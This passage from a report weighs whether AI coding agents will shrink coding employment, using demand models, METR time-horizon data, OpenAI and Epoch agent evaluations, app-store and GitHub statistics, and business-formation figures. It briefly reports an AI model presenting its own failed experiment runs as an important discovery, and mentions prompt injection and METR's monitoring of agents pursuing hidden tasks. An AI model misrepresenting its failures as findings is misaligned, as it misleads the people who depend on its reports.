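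The ability to ask for clarification may be the most important of these for coders. Much of the work of specifying software is talking with the customer and finding out that their actual problem isn't the one in the request. If an agent can do that, then build and maintain the program, the customer no longer needs a coder.

Even very strong demand wouldn't save coding jobs then. Suppose customers buy four times as much software whenever the price halves, and that each unit needs computing worth 5% of the old price plus whatever human work is left. Coders' employment would change like this:

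| Human work left in each unit | Software sold | Coders employed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (before agents) | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 44 | 4.4 |
| 1/20 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 1/100 | 278 | 2.8 |
| 1/1,000 | 384 | 0.38 |

(Sales and employment are multiples of their levels before agents.)

The cost of computing stops the price of software from falling much further, so sales level off while each unit takes less and less human work. Coding jobs would rise sharply before most of them disappeared. A rise in 2026 or 2027 therefore wouldn't show that Amodei is wrong about the long-term outcome.

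McCrory replies that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". Every occupation that the US Labor Department catalogues includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle, and people who know their field get better results from it and recover better when it makes mistakes. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could have replaced coders by July 2026, but a weaker reason to doubt that it eventually will, because if Amodei is right, AI's abilities would look just as uneven until it took over the last of his islands of human work.

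Another common reply is comparative advantage, which Amodei himself calls very powerful, but it is a reason to expect work for people in general, not specifically for coders. Even if AI were better than people at everything, it would make sense to use limited computing power where AI's lead is largest and leave the rest to people. If that lead is largest in coding, coders would move into other occupations.

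Legal responsibility, which Narayanan and Kapoor stress, probably protects some coders' jobs. But the company that sold a faulty payroll program or the hospital that used it will often be liable, and either can pay damages or buy insurance without employing a coder. Responsibility creates work for coders when a regulator, insurer or customer requires a qualified person to read the code. This seems likely for aircraft and medical devices and much less likely for a restaurant's booking page.

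The most convincing reply to this case, at least for the next few years, is that companies will adopt AI slowly. A bank that takes five years to trust an agent with its accounts will pay coders for those five years, however good the agent is. That delay may be enough to reassure a 58-year-old coder, but it should reassure a student choosing a degree less, because most of the student's career would come after it.

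### Software by people who can't code

Altman himself gave pessimists one of their best examples. In September 2026 he told Mike Allen of Axios, in *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"*, about a man who had used GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to make software for one task in "this tiny corner of this tiny industry". The man had sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. Altman said that hiring software engineers to build it would have cost "millions of dollars". He also mentioned a computer game, made with the newer model GPT-6 Astra, that probably only OpenAI's staff would find funny. Previously, nobody could have justified making a full game for a few thousand players.

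If each customer pays $500 a month, the product brings in $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year. If engineers would have charged $3 million to write it, the revenue would have taken ten years to cover their bill, so nobody would have hired them and no coder lost work. But Altman told the bankers in 2025 that an application might have cost $100,000 to write in 2020. At that price, the man could have paid a coder and earned the money back in four months, which would mean that a coder lost a contract to GPT-5.6. In both cases, coders were paid nothing for a useful new program.

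Levie expects unmet demand like this to create work for engineers, but these people are meeting it themselves. They may also take customers from existing suppliers. If some of the 50 had been paying an established software company, that company now has less money for its coders.

The evidence that this is happening on a large scale is thin. Americans filed more than three million applications to start businesses in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half since records began in 2005. But The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* points out that the boom began during the pandemic, before chatbots were usable. Nobody has shown how many of the new software businesses survive a year, what they earn or whether their customers keep paying. Axios wrote that most people are "doers, not dreamers" who lack the time or AI skills to start a company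 on the side.

Optimists can answer that amateurs' software will need professional upkeep. Fifty paying customers will want bugs fixed and their data kept safe, and someone who can't read code can't easily tell whether an agent's repair made things worse. A business with $300,000 a year could afford to hire a coder, at least part-time.

Suppose amateurs make 10 million programs a year that are worth maintaining, and each lasts five years and needs one day of a coder's time per year. There would then be 50 million such programs at any moment, enough to employ about 230,000 people full-time, or around 1% of the world's coders. If each program needed a month a year instead, upkeep would be one of the largest sources of coding work in the world. But few people would pay for that much work on a small program, especially once agents can do most of the maintenance.

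Successful products might not lead to much hiring either. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that teams of only a few people were already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

### More software in fewer hours

Coders could have less work even if they made all the extra software themselves. Suppose they produce 1,000 units of software a year at 100 hours each, or 100,000 hours in total. If demand then grows 20-fold and AI agents cut the hours per unit 50-fold, coders would produce 20,000 units at two hours each. That would take 40,000 hours, or 40% of the old total.

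In this example, everyone would stay employed only if customers wanted 50 times as much software. One reason to doubt that they would is that people's attention is scarce, as Altman himself said. An office worker who uses ten programs might spend two hours a year learning what is new in each. With 20 times as many programs, that learning would take 400 hours, a fifth of the working year, and the worker would refuse new software even if it were free.

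Budgets matter more when software stays fairly expensive. If the cost of sales staff, lawyers and computing keeps the price from falling by more than half, a company with a fixed software budget can buy at most twice as much, not 20 times as much.

A company also has to find work for its newly productive coders. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that businesses often have a choice between "cost savings", meaning the same output from fewer people, and "innovation", meaning more output from the same people. He expects the market to produce both eventually, according to Fortune (2026). At the New York event he added that doing more with the same resources "requires creativity". Cutting staff takes much less creativity, and the savings appear in the next quarter's accounts, while a new product might take two years to earn anything.

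These limits aren't fixed, though. Much software runs in the background and needs nobody's attention, and agents may become heavy users of software themselves, although they may also write the programs they need. The 50-fold fall in hours is an assumption too. If review and testing remain slow and agents only halve the hours per unit of software, a 20-fold rise in demand would create ten times as much work. The pessimistic result depends on agents being very good, so this argument is much stronger when combined with the argument that they will do the whole job.

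### Old tasks and new ones

Economists usually study automation by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe two opposing effects. Machines take over some tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect), while new tasks appear in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect). They also include the extra demand that comes with lower prices (the productivity effect).

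Suppose a piece of software takes coders 100 hours, and agents take over 50 of those hours. Using agents also creates 20 hours of new work, such as supervising them and checking for security holes that no human would have written. Each piece of software now takes 70 hours of human work, so output has to grow by about 43% to keep every coder employed. If agents then learn to supervise each other and the 20 new hours disappear, output has to be double its original level.

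It is unclear whether new tasks will appear quickly enough, and the historical evidence is mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, slower creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. New tasks kept appearing during that period, but too slowly to offset the displacement.

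*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, uses the same approach to work out what AI might do to the US economy by 2030. Korinek is the economist on Carnegie's list, and McCrory also contributed. The paper's three scenarios, which have no probabilities attached, rest on assumptions about how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new human tasks appear for each one it automates.

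| Scenario | US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Workers' share of national income | Workers' total income, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 59.4% | +0.6% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 56.1% | +1.3% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | 45.2% | −0.3% |

(Workers' share is 60% without AI. The last column follows from the other two.)

Workers' total income is almost the same in all three scenarios. In the extreme one, GDP is nearly a third higher, but workers get almost none of the gain. Anthropic's policy framework on jobs mentions a harsher possibility from earlier research by Korinek, in which output doubles and wages collapse.

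Office workers do much worse than average. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's office work by 2030 and creates essentially no new office tasks for people. Nearly one in five office workers is unemployed, and those with jobs earn 11.5% less than they would without AI. Everyone else earns 34% more, because a richer economy needs more builders and nurses and AI can't do their physical work. Coders may have to retrain as electricians or nurses, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's plain-language guide to the scenarios. In the substantial scenario, which is much milder, AI displaces about one office worker in 25 by 2030.

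None of these figures is a forecast for coders. Korinek and colleagues group coders with managers, sales staff and office clerks, who may face quite different demand for their work. They also assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, which means that if one task becomes ten times cheaper, the economy buys only about three times as much of it and spends about a third as much on it, before counting any general growth. Part of the predicted decline in office work follows from that assumption. It may be reasonable for office work as a whole, but people who think demand for software is highly elastic would reject it for coding. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the jobs most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

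The model's timing is probably more useful than its exact numbers. Almost all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects on jobs so far could mean either that AI's effect will stay modest or that a much larger change has only just begun.

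## How much of a coder's work AI agents do

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep an essential part of software work, while Amodei expects AI to take over the remaining tasks one after another. Tests of what agents can do alone can't settle this dispute, but they give some idea of how much of the work still needs people and how fast that share is shrinking.

### How long a task an agent can finish

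The best-known measure is the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They timed people with the right expertise on a range of software tasks. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and looked at how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

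The hours on METR's chart measure the task, not how long the model works, though people often misread this. A model with a horizon of eight hours might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

Write *t* for the time a person needs and *H* for the model's horizon. METR's original method amounts to fitting this curve for the chance of success:

*p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)*

The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, *p* is one half, whatever *b* is.

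In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' horizons now reach up to 27 hours and are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise each year. In the original paper, horizons doubled every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. If the faster pace continued, models would reach a month of full-time work by about September 2027.

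The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR needed one because, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), the newest models could do nearly everything in the old set by February 2026. Changing the tasks makes comparisons over time rougher. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, describes a forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. That looked too low within weeks, when METR put one new model at about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

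METR's time horizons are much less certain than the rate at which they double. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis of METR's chart while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, some of which are estimates for tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

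Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some early progress look less impressive, but nearly all the growth since March 2025 has come in the harder range.

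### What success half the time is worth

If an AI agent's finished code is wrong half the time, its usefulness depends mostly on how easily someone can spot the failures.

If an automatic test can distinguish good results from bad ones, a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 94% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that misinterprets a task once will often do so again. But many results can't be tested this way, or the test misses things that matter. METR noted in March 2026 that many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, would not be accepted into the real projects.

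Someone who can't check the result needs a much higher success rate, and the horizon shrinks quickly as that rate rises. If we set *b* to 1 for simplicity, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, 90% on tasks of 3 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

Most coders are somewhere in between. They can check the agent's work, but it takes time. Suppose a task would take a coder 27 hours. She gives it to an agent and spends *c* hours checking the result, and if it is wrong, she throws it away and does the job herself. If *p* is the chance that the result is right, she spends *c + 27 × (1 − p)* hours on average.

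| Agent's success rate | Coder's hours if checking takes 3 | Gain in output per coder | Coder's hours if checking takes 10 | Gain in output per coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 | 1.6× | 23.5 | 1.1× |
| 80% | 8.4 | 3.2× | 15.4 | 1.8× |
| 90% | 5.7 | 4.7× | 12.7 | 2.1× |
| 99% | 3.3 | 8.3× | 10.3 | 2.6× |

If a coder took three hours to check work that would have taken her 27 hours to do, she would be only nine times as productive, even if the agent made no mistakes. For the tenfold gain that Altman described to the bankers, she would have to check that work in 2.7 hours or less, and the agent would still have to be right every time.

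The table understates how much agents help in one way, since a failed attempt is often a decent start. But it also leaves out the failures she doesn't catch. If the agent succeeds half the time and she misses one failure in ten, then of every 100 tasks she accepts 55 results, and 5 of those are broken. That may be fine for a restaurant's booking page, but a bank would want fewer errors.

### How agents do on real work

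OpenAI has estimated how many of the tasks its own researchers give AI agents are completed without help. According to *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These AI researchers and the engineers who support them do more specialized work than most coders, but much of it is programming.

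Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, where a model is learning and something may go wrong, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes this as stumbling on core software engineering. That description is fair, though inference code is unusually demanding because small inefficiencies in it cost OpenAI a lot of money.

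A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a time horizon of about two hours, compared with METR's estimate of 27 hours. Several things could explain the gap. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite right answer, while a researcher's request may be vague, depend on something a colleague said last week, or be impossible. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also makes clear that the figure covers only tasks that researchers delegated. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate will understate the progress.

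Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between benchmark trends and OpenAI's internal data discredits the popular forecasts. He compares the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success. Extending METR's trend with other benchmark scores gives almost 27 hours for the best models of September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times the length in OpenAI's data, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

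Part of that ratio comes from the extrapolation. METR's own 27-hour figure is for 50% success, so its figure for 80% must be shorter, perhaps 7 hours on the simple curve above. But 7 hours is still about 35 times 12 minutes. Naam seems right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how long a job a coder can hand to an agent without supervising it.

When agents complete longer tasks, they have usually had a person's help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, shows that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That figure covers the six months before the report came out. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases, so all these percentages are approximate.

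Even so, researchers clearly find the agents worth having. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October, that had risen to $2,400 a day, or about half a million dollars over a working year. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a company that did would need each coder to get much more done.

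### Whether coders finish sooner

An agent can complete many tasks and still save its user little time if explaining and correcting the work takes as long as doing it. METR ran the best-known test of this in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and modify. They worked on 246 tasks in large projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with some of the best models of the time.

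The developers took 19% longer to finish the tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown METR measured is now out of date. The models were several generations older than today's, the sample was small, and people who know a project very well have the least to gain from help. But the gap between how fast coders thought they worked and how fast they actually worked still matters, because much of the talk about productivity relies on coders' own reports. Altman's tenfold figure came from such reports, and he quoted it in the same month that METR published its trial.

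METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer models and reported in February 2026 that they do speed developers up materially, though it couldn't say by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to do without AI on work they expected it to speed up. That removed the tasks AI could speed up most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed. Many developers also ran agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to define.

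No equivalent of the 2025 trial measures what coders gain from AI in 2026, and there may never be one, because a randomized trial needs people who are willing to work without the tool.

### What people still do

Simon Willison, a professional software engineer for 27 years, told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky in November 2026 that the job had changed more in the past year than in the rest of his career combined (Rachitsky, 2026, *Coding is solved—now what do we do?*). In *Lenny's Podcast*, his notes on the conversation, Willison (2026) writes that half of the engineers he can observe now write 95% of their code with AI.

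Asked whether the world will still need experienced engineers, Willison said they are responsible for knowing what is possible to build and whether it is a good idea, weighing the trade-offs, and making sure the result is fast and secure. He said only "the ability to sit down and type out the code" is fading, and that many people had enjoyed that part most. He credits his engineering skills for how fast he can work with agents.

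Willison, who does this work every day, gives an account close to Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich. He also said he has trouble imagining non-specialists making software good enough for other people to use. Altman's story about the man with 50 paying customers looks like a counterexample, though perhaps not a very strong one, because it involves a single product that nobody outside has examined, and security problems tend to show up later.

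OpenAI's September report describes a similar division of labour. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a model. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, perhaps because agents plan badly or just because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

There is better evidence that judgment is a weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff, who considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

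Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models its own employees' work and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models.

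A coder reviewing agents' work has to catch mistakes like that one. The code may run and the tests may pass even though the conclusion is nonsense. Hong and colleagues point out that any of this work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had handed it in. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch later tested these two newer models and four others, and that none met its standard for employees.

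### Whether the human part will last

AI companies train models for coding largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. This works best when scoring is quick, cheap and accurate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It adds that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

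A reasonable guess is that AI agents will take over a coder's remaining tasks in order of how easily someone can check the results. Agents should take over speeding up code early, because a program can time another program. Much of security work should follow, because it is easy to tell whether an attempted break-in worked, although showing that no break-in is possible is far harder than finding one.

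Prompt injection is a security problem in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Willison used to think this problem was impossible to solve, but now thinks it may be solved. That is one expert's opinion about one problem, but it probably weakens the argument that security work will keep coders employed.

It is harder to judge how much code review AI agents could do. Companies could train a reviewing model on years of code changes and the faults that later turned up in them. But some of what a good reviewer looks for, such as whether the next person will understand the code, may not matter until years later. METR has tested a related idea, in which one model watches another and flags it for pursuing a hidden extra task. The results depended on how capable the watching model was compared with the agent.

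Deciding what to build gives the slowest and noisiest feedback. Taking responsibility for failures isn't a skill that a model could learn, but it will probably protect only some coders' jobs, as the last section argued.

Despite slow feedback, models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, Kinniment and colleagues found. In February 2026 an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job, and AI failed at every task. By October Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch was also partly automating that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect AI to become reliable at more tasks in the same way. An agent that meets 90% of a task's requirements leaves a person to find and fix the rest, while one that meets them all can take over the task. A coder could therefore see little change in a task for a long time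 and then lose it within a few months.

OpenAI has seen something similar in work that few people would have called routine. Several of its teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Besides writing code, experienced engineers helped colleagues with this kind of troubleshooting, but researchers now take much of it to agents.

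Some forecasters expect AI agents to do the rest of the work soon. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI's contribution explained most of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, though Anthropic had blacked out parts of the evidence. After reading METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts forward. They now think that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, AI will probably become so capable in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI.

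If they are right, the coder's judgment seems unlikely to stay necessary for long, since AI research involves choosing what to build as well as building it. Naam's 12 minutes is a good reason to doubt the date. AI research may also be easier to automate than it sounds, because a lab can train a small model, measure it, and learn within days whether an idea works. Most software has no such quick measure. A payroll company finds out whether a new feature was worth building when its customers renew their contracts a year later, and even then it can't be sure they stayed because of the feature.

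## Whether people are buying and building more software

A count of new software is, on its own, weak evidence about coders' prospects, because it includes features that no customer cares about. Altman's claim holds only if demand for software grows faster than output per coder. In the simple model, where coders' labour is the only cost, this depends on customers' total spending on software, which equals the number of coders times their pay. If pay stays the same, 10% more spending supports 10% more coders, however many programs it buys. If some of the spending goes to AI companies, that part doesn't support any coders.

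### How much software people are making

People are making far more software than they were in early 2025, when the first widely used coding agents came out. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares public records of new software with signs of what customers buy. The App Store row below uses estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower, and the other rows come from the paper.

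| What is counted | Growth | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code uploads to public projects on GitHub | 80% in a year, to the first quarter of 2026 | Companies' private code, and whether any of it works |
| New public projects on GitHub | 67% in a year | The same, and how many projects are empty or abandoned |
| New packages for the Python language | 23% a year since February 2025, after 1% a year in the ChatGPT period before | Spam, and whether anyone uses them |
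| New packages for the Rust language | 123% a year since February 2025, after 19% | The same |
| New apps in Apple's App Store | About 100% in a year, to the first half of 2026 | Business software, and whether anyone opens the app |

(A package is reusable code that other programs build on.)

GitHub uploads had previously grown by about 15% a year. The increase was also widespread, with growth in 99% of the 184 economies in the data.

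Agents are doing a lot of this work. In September 2026, Malo and colleagues found 16.5 million public code changes that credited an AI tool, about 20 times as many as a year earlier, and many people who use agents don't credit them. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that agents had built a large share of the new projects in its sample almost entirely by themselves. Agents may not account for all the growth, however, because changes in the package registries' rules and a wave of spam could also have raised the totals.

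*The Vibe Coding Effect* (Tilley, 2026) reports that the number of new apps per year on the App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. Developers added almost 560,000 more between January and June 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). Sensor Tower estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 84%, while *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (MacStories, 2026) cites an estimate of 60% from Appfigures.

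### How much of it people use

The number of new apps doubled in the first half of 2026, but downloads rose only 2%, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026).

Demirer and colleagues found that much of the extra code never reaches an app store. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer a year earlier. Developers who used all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone) saved 180% more code changes. But they contributed to only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions for other people to use. With agents that work alongside a person, lines of code rose by 741% and releases by 20%.

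They also found that total use of new apps in their first three months was flat or falling in Apple's store, Google's Android store and Google's store for Chrome browser extensions, even though more new apps were appearing. Apps with almost no audience also became more common. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

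Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that the new apps aren't giving people a better choice of niche products, which seems too strong. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, about a third more apps found a small audience. Total use didn't grow, so more developers were presumably sharing the same users. Some of those users may have been happier, but it is hard to see how this would pay for more coders.

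The flat totals also don't prove that demand for software is inelastic. Most phone apps were already free to download, so cheaper development couldn't lower their price. People's attention is the main limit on their use, as Altman said of start-ups' products. The data run only to early 2026, and it can take more than three months for users to discover a good app. Most importantly, the study leaves out software that companies buy from specialists or write for themselves, where Levie and other optimists expect most of the new demand.

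The Craft suite illustrates the gap between quantity and value. It is a set of 12 open-source programs meant to replace Photoshop, Word, Excel and other commercial products. In 12 days of public work in the autumn of 2026, its contributors and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of code. Malo and colleagues report more than four million downloads of its files, though that total includes automatic updates. According to the project's own plans, the typical program is 50% ready for real work.

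### What customers pay for

The broadest figures on spending come from the US national accounts, which count software as an investment and divide it into three kinds. Between 2022 and 2025, packaged software, which a supplier sells to many customers, rose from 46.3% of software investment to 49.6%. Software that firms write for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%, and custom software that they order from outside fell from 39.7% to 37.1%.

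The optimists' argument about unmet demand would predict the opposite, since cheaper coding should help custom and in-house software most. But these are shares, so spending on custom software would still have grown if total software investment rose by more than 7% over the three years. The figures also end before most of the surge in agents' abilities. And the government values in-house software by what firms pay the people who write it, so if the same staff write five times as much with agents, the recorded value doesn't change. The series is therefore a poor measure of the amount of software that companies have, but a fairly good measure of how much money goes to the coders who make it.

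Surveys pick up changes in buying that the national accounts would miss. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in organizations across 97 countries in May and June 2026. According to Malo and colleagues, 32% said their employer had passed up at least one purchase, either a whole program or a single feature, because its own staff could make an equivalent with coding agents. One skipped purchase is enough to count, so the 32% would include someone whose employer passed up a $20-a-month tool but kept paying millions to its main suppliers. In a 2026 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow, 18.6% of people who build software in-house said they were replacing a paid supplier. Far more were writing small scripts or tools for their own team.

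Consumers are spending more on AI itself. Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026) ("AI is creating an age of too many apps") cites figures from the venture capital firm a16z that show US revenue from productivity apps up by about 100%, mostly because of ChatGPT and Claude. Revenue from games, the largest category, fell. Only about 3% of US consumers were paying for AI themselves in early 2026, though that share had doubled in a year. So a few AI companies, rather than the hundreds of thousands of new apps, dominate the one part of the app market where revenue is booming.

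Small customers who used to hire freelancers seem to be buying less. In their latest results before mid-October 2026, the freelance marketplace Fiverr reported 21.9% fewer active buyers than a year earlier and 15.5% less marketplace revenue, while its larger rival Upwork reported a 3.6% fall in the value of work sold. Fiverr's managers partly blamed AI. Both sites also sell design, writing and other services, so it is unclear how much of the decline was in coding work.

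### What has happened to software companies

Salesforce's revenue in the quarter to 31 October 2026 was a record $11.6 billion, up 13% on a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without the $470 million from Informatica, a company it bought, revenue would have grown by about 8%. Salesforce sells subscriptions to software for managing customers, and office workers could plausibly build at least parts of that with agents, so its sales should be suffering if customers were abandoning software companies for tools of their own.

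Wheatley (2026) reported in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that Salesforce's shares fell sharply after it forecast growth of 8–10% for the following quarter, less than investors had hoped for. Willison thought GitLab's share price, which had halved earlier, could reflect doubts about its growth as agents took some of its main market. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may not match what customers do. The revenue of one software company, even one as large as Salesforce, is also a small sample.

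Established companies can also sell AI themselves. Salesforce's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in its fiscal third quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Annual recurring revenue from its main agent product and a related data product was nearly $3.9 billion in earlier figures, or about 8% of the revenue it expects this year. Customers might otherwise have spent some of that money on Salesforce's older products.

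When a customer builds its own tool, it spends part of what it saves on subscriptions on building and running that tool. Malo and colleagues describe the software company Lucid, which looked at commercial tools for researching its customers' accounts and then built its own, called Archie. Lucid still had to pay to use the AI, review the code, do the security work and plan for maintenance. Some of that money pays for coders' work, and the rest goes to AI companies and the owners of data centres.

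Those owners report more business than they can handle. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon saying in the second quarter of 2026 that they couldn't meet demand for computing. He adds that Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in July at twice the price of Opus 5 for the same amount of output. That doesn't necessarily make software more expensive to produce, because a better model may need fewer attempts and existing abilities quickly get cheaper. On one coding benchmark, the cost of solving at least 60% of the tasks fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 eight months later. Demand for computing also comes from every use of AI, so it doesn't measure how much money has left software companies.

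The damage to software companies could also be hard to see in their customer numbers. A firm that could credibly build its own screen recorder may use that option to negotiate a lower price for the commercial one. The supplier would keep the customer but have less money to pay coders.

### The record number of new businesses

Axios reported a record of more than three million new businesses in the first half of 2026, but that figure counts applications for a tax number, and most applicants never employ anyone. Business Report's *America’s startup boom is real, but it’s not creating as many jobs* gives the exact figure as 3.23 million, up 12.1% on the first half of 2025.

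The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) reports 531,423 business applications for that month and projects that 29,741 of them, or 5.6%, will lead to a business with a payroll within a year. The average since 2005 has been 10.2%, according to Finder (2026). The recent percentages are model estimates, because the bureau has actual one-year results only for applications made up to December 2022. If AI has changed how often new businesses hire, the model may not yet reflect that.

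Applications to start a business have been roughly level since late 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 535,041 in November 2025 and expected 31,434 of them to become employers (*Business Formation Statistics*, 2025). In September 2026, it counted 534,947 and expected 29,022 to become employers, about 8% fewer (*Business Formation Statistics*, 2026).

Very little of the record can be tied to AI. The information sector, which includes software publishers, media and telecoms, filed only 12,999 of June's applications. Retailers filed more than seven times as many. There were about 350,000 more applications in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. If June was a typical month, the information sector filed about 78,000 in those six months, which would account for less than a quarter of the increase even if the sector had filed none a year earlier. Some software start-ups are instead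 counted under professional services, a much larger category that also includes lawyers and accountants.

AI may still have encouraged people to open shops and cleaning firms by helping with the paperwork, as Altman's Uber driver found. These figures can't confirm or rule that out.

### Whether demand is growing fast enough

Whether the number of coding jobs grows depends on ε, the price elasticity of demand for software. There doesn't seem to be a direct estimate of ε for software as a whole. Bessen calls demand "elastic" but gives no number.

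Bessen's figures at least show how uncertain any estimate of ε would be. If software output has grown by 9.3% a year since 2022 while output per developer grew by 6.0%, and if prices fell in line with productivity and caused all the growth in demand, then ε is about 1.5, well above the simple model's threshold of 1. But part of that growth had nothing to do with prices. If demand would have grown by more than about 3.1% a year at constant prices, then ε is below 1, and the productivity gains on their own were reducing the number of jobs. Growth that fast is quite plausible for software. It is also uncertain whether the 9.3% figure refers to the years since 2022.

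A better estimate would need prices that fell for some customers but not others, for example because one supplier's coders got agents a year before a competitor's did. Nobody appears to have done that study, and it would be difficult because agents change what the software can do as well as its price.

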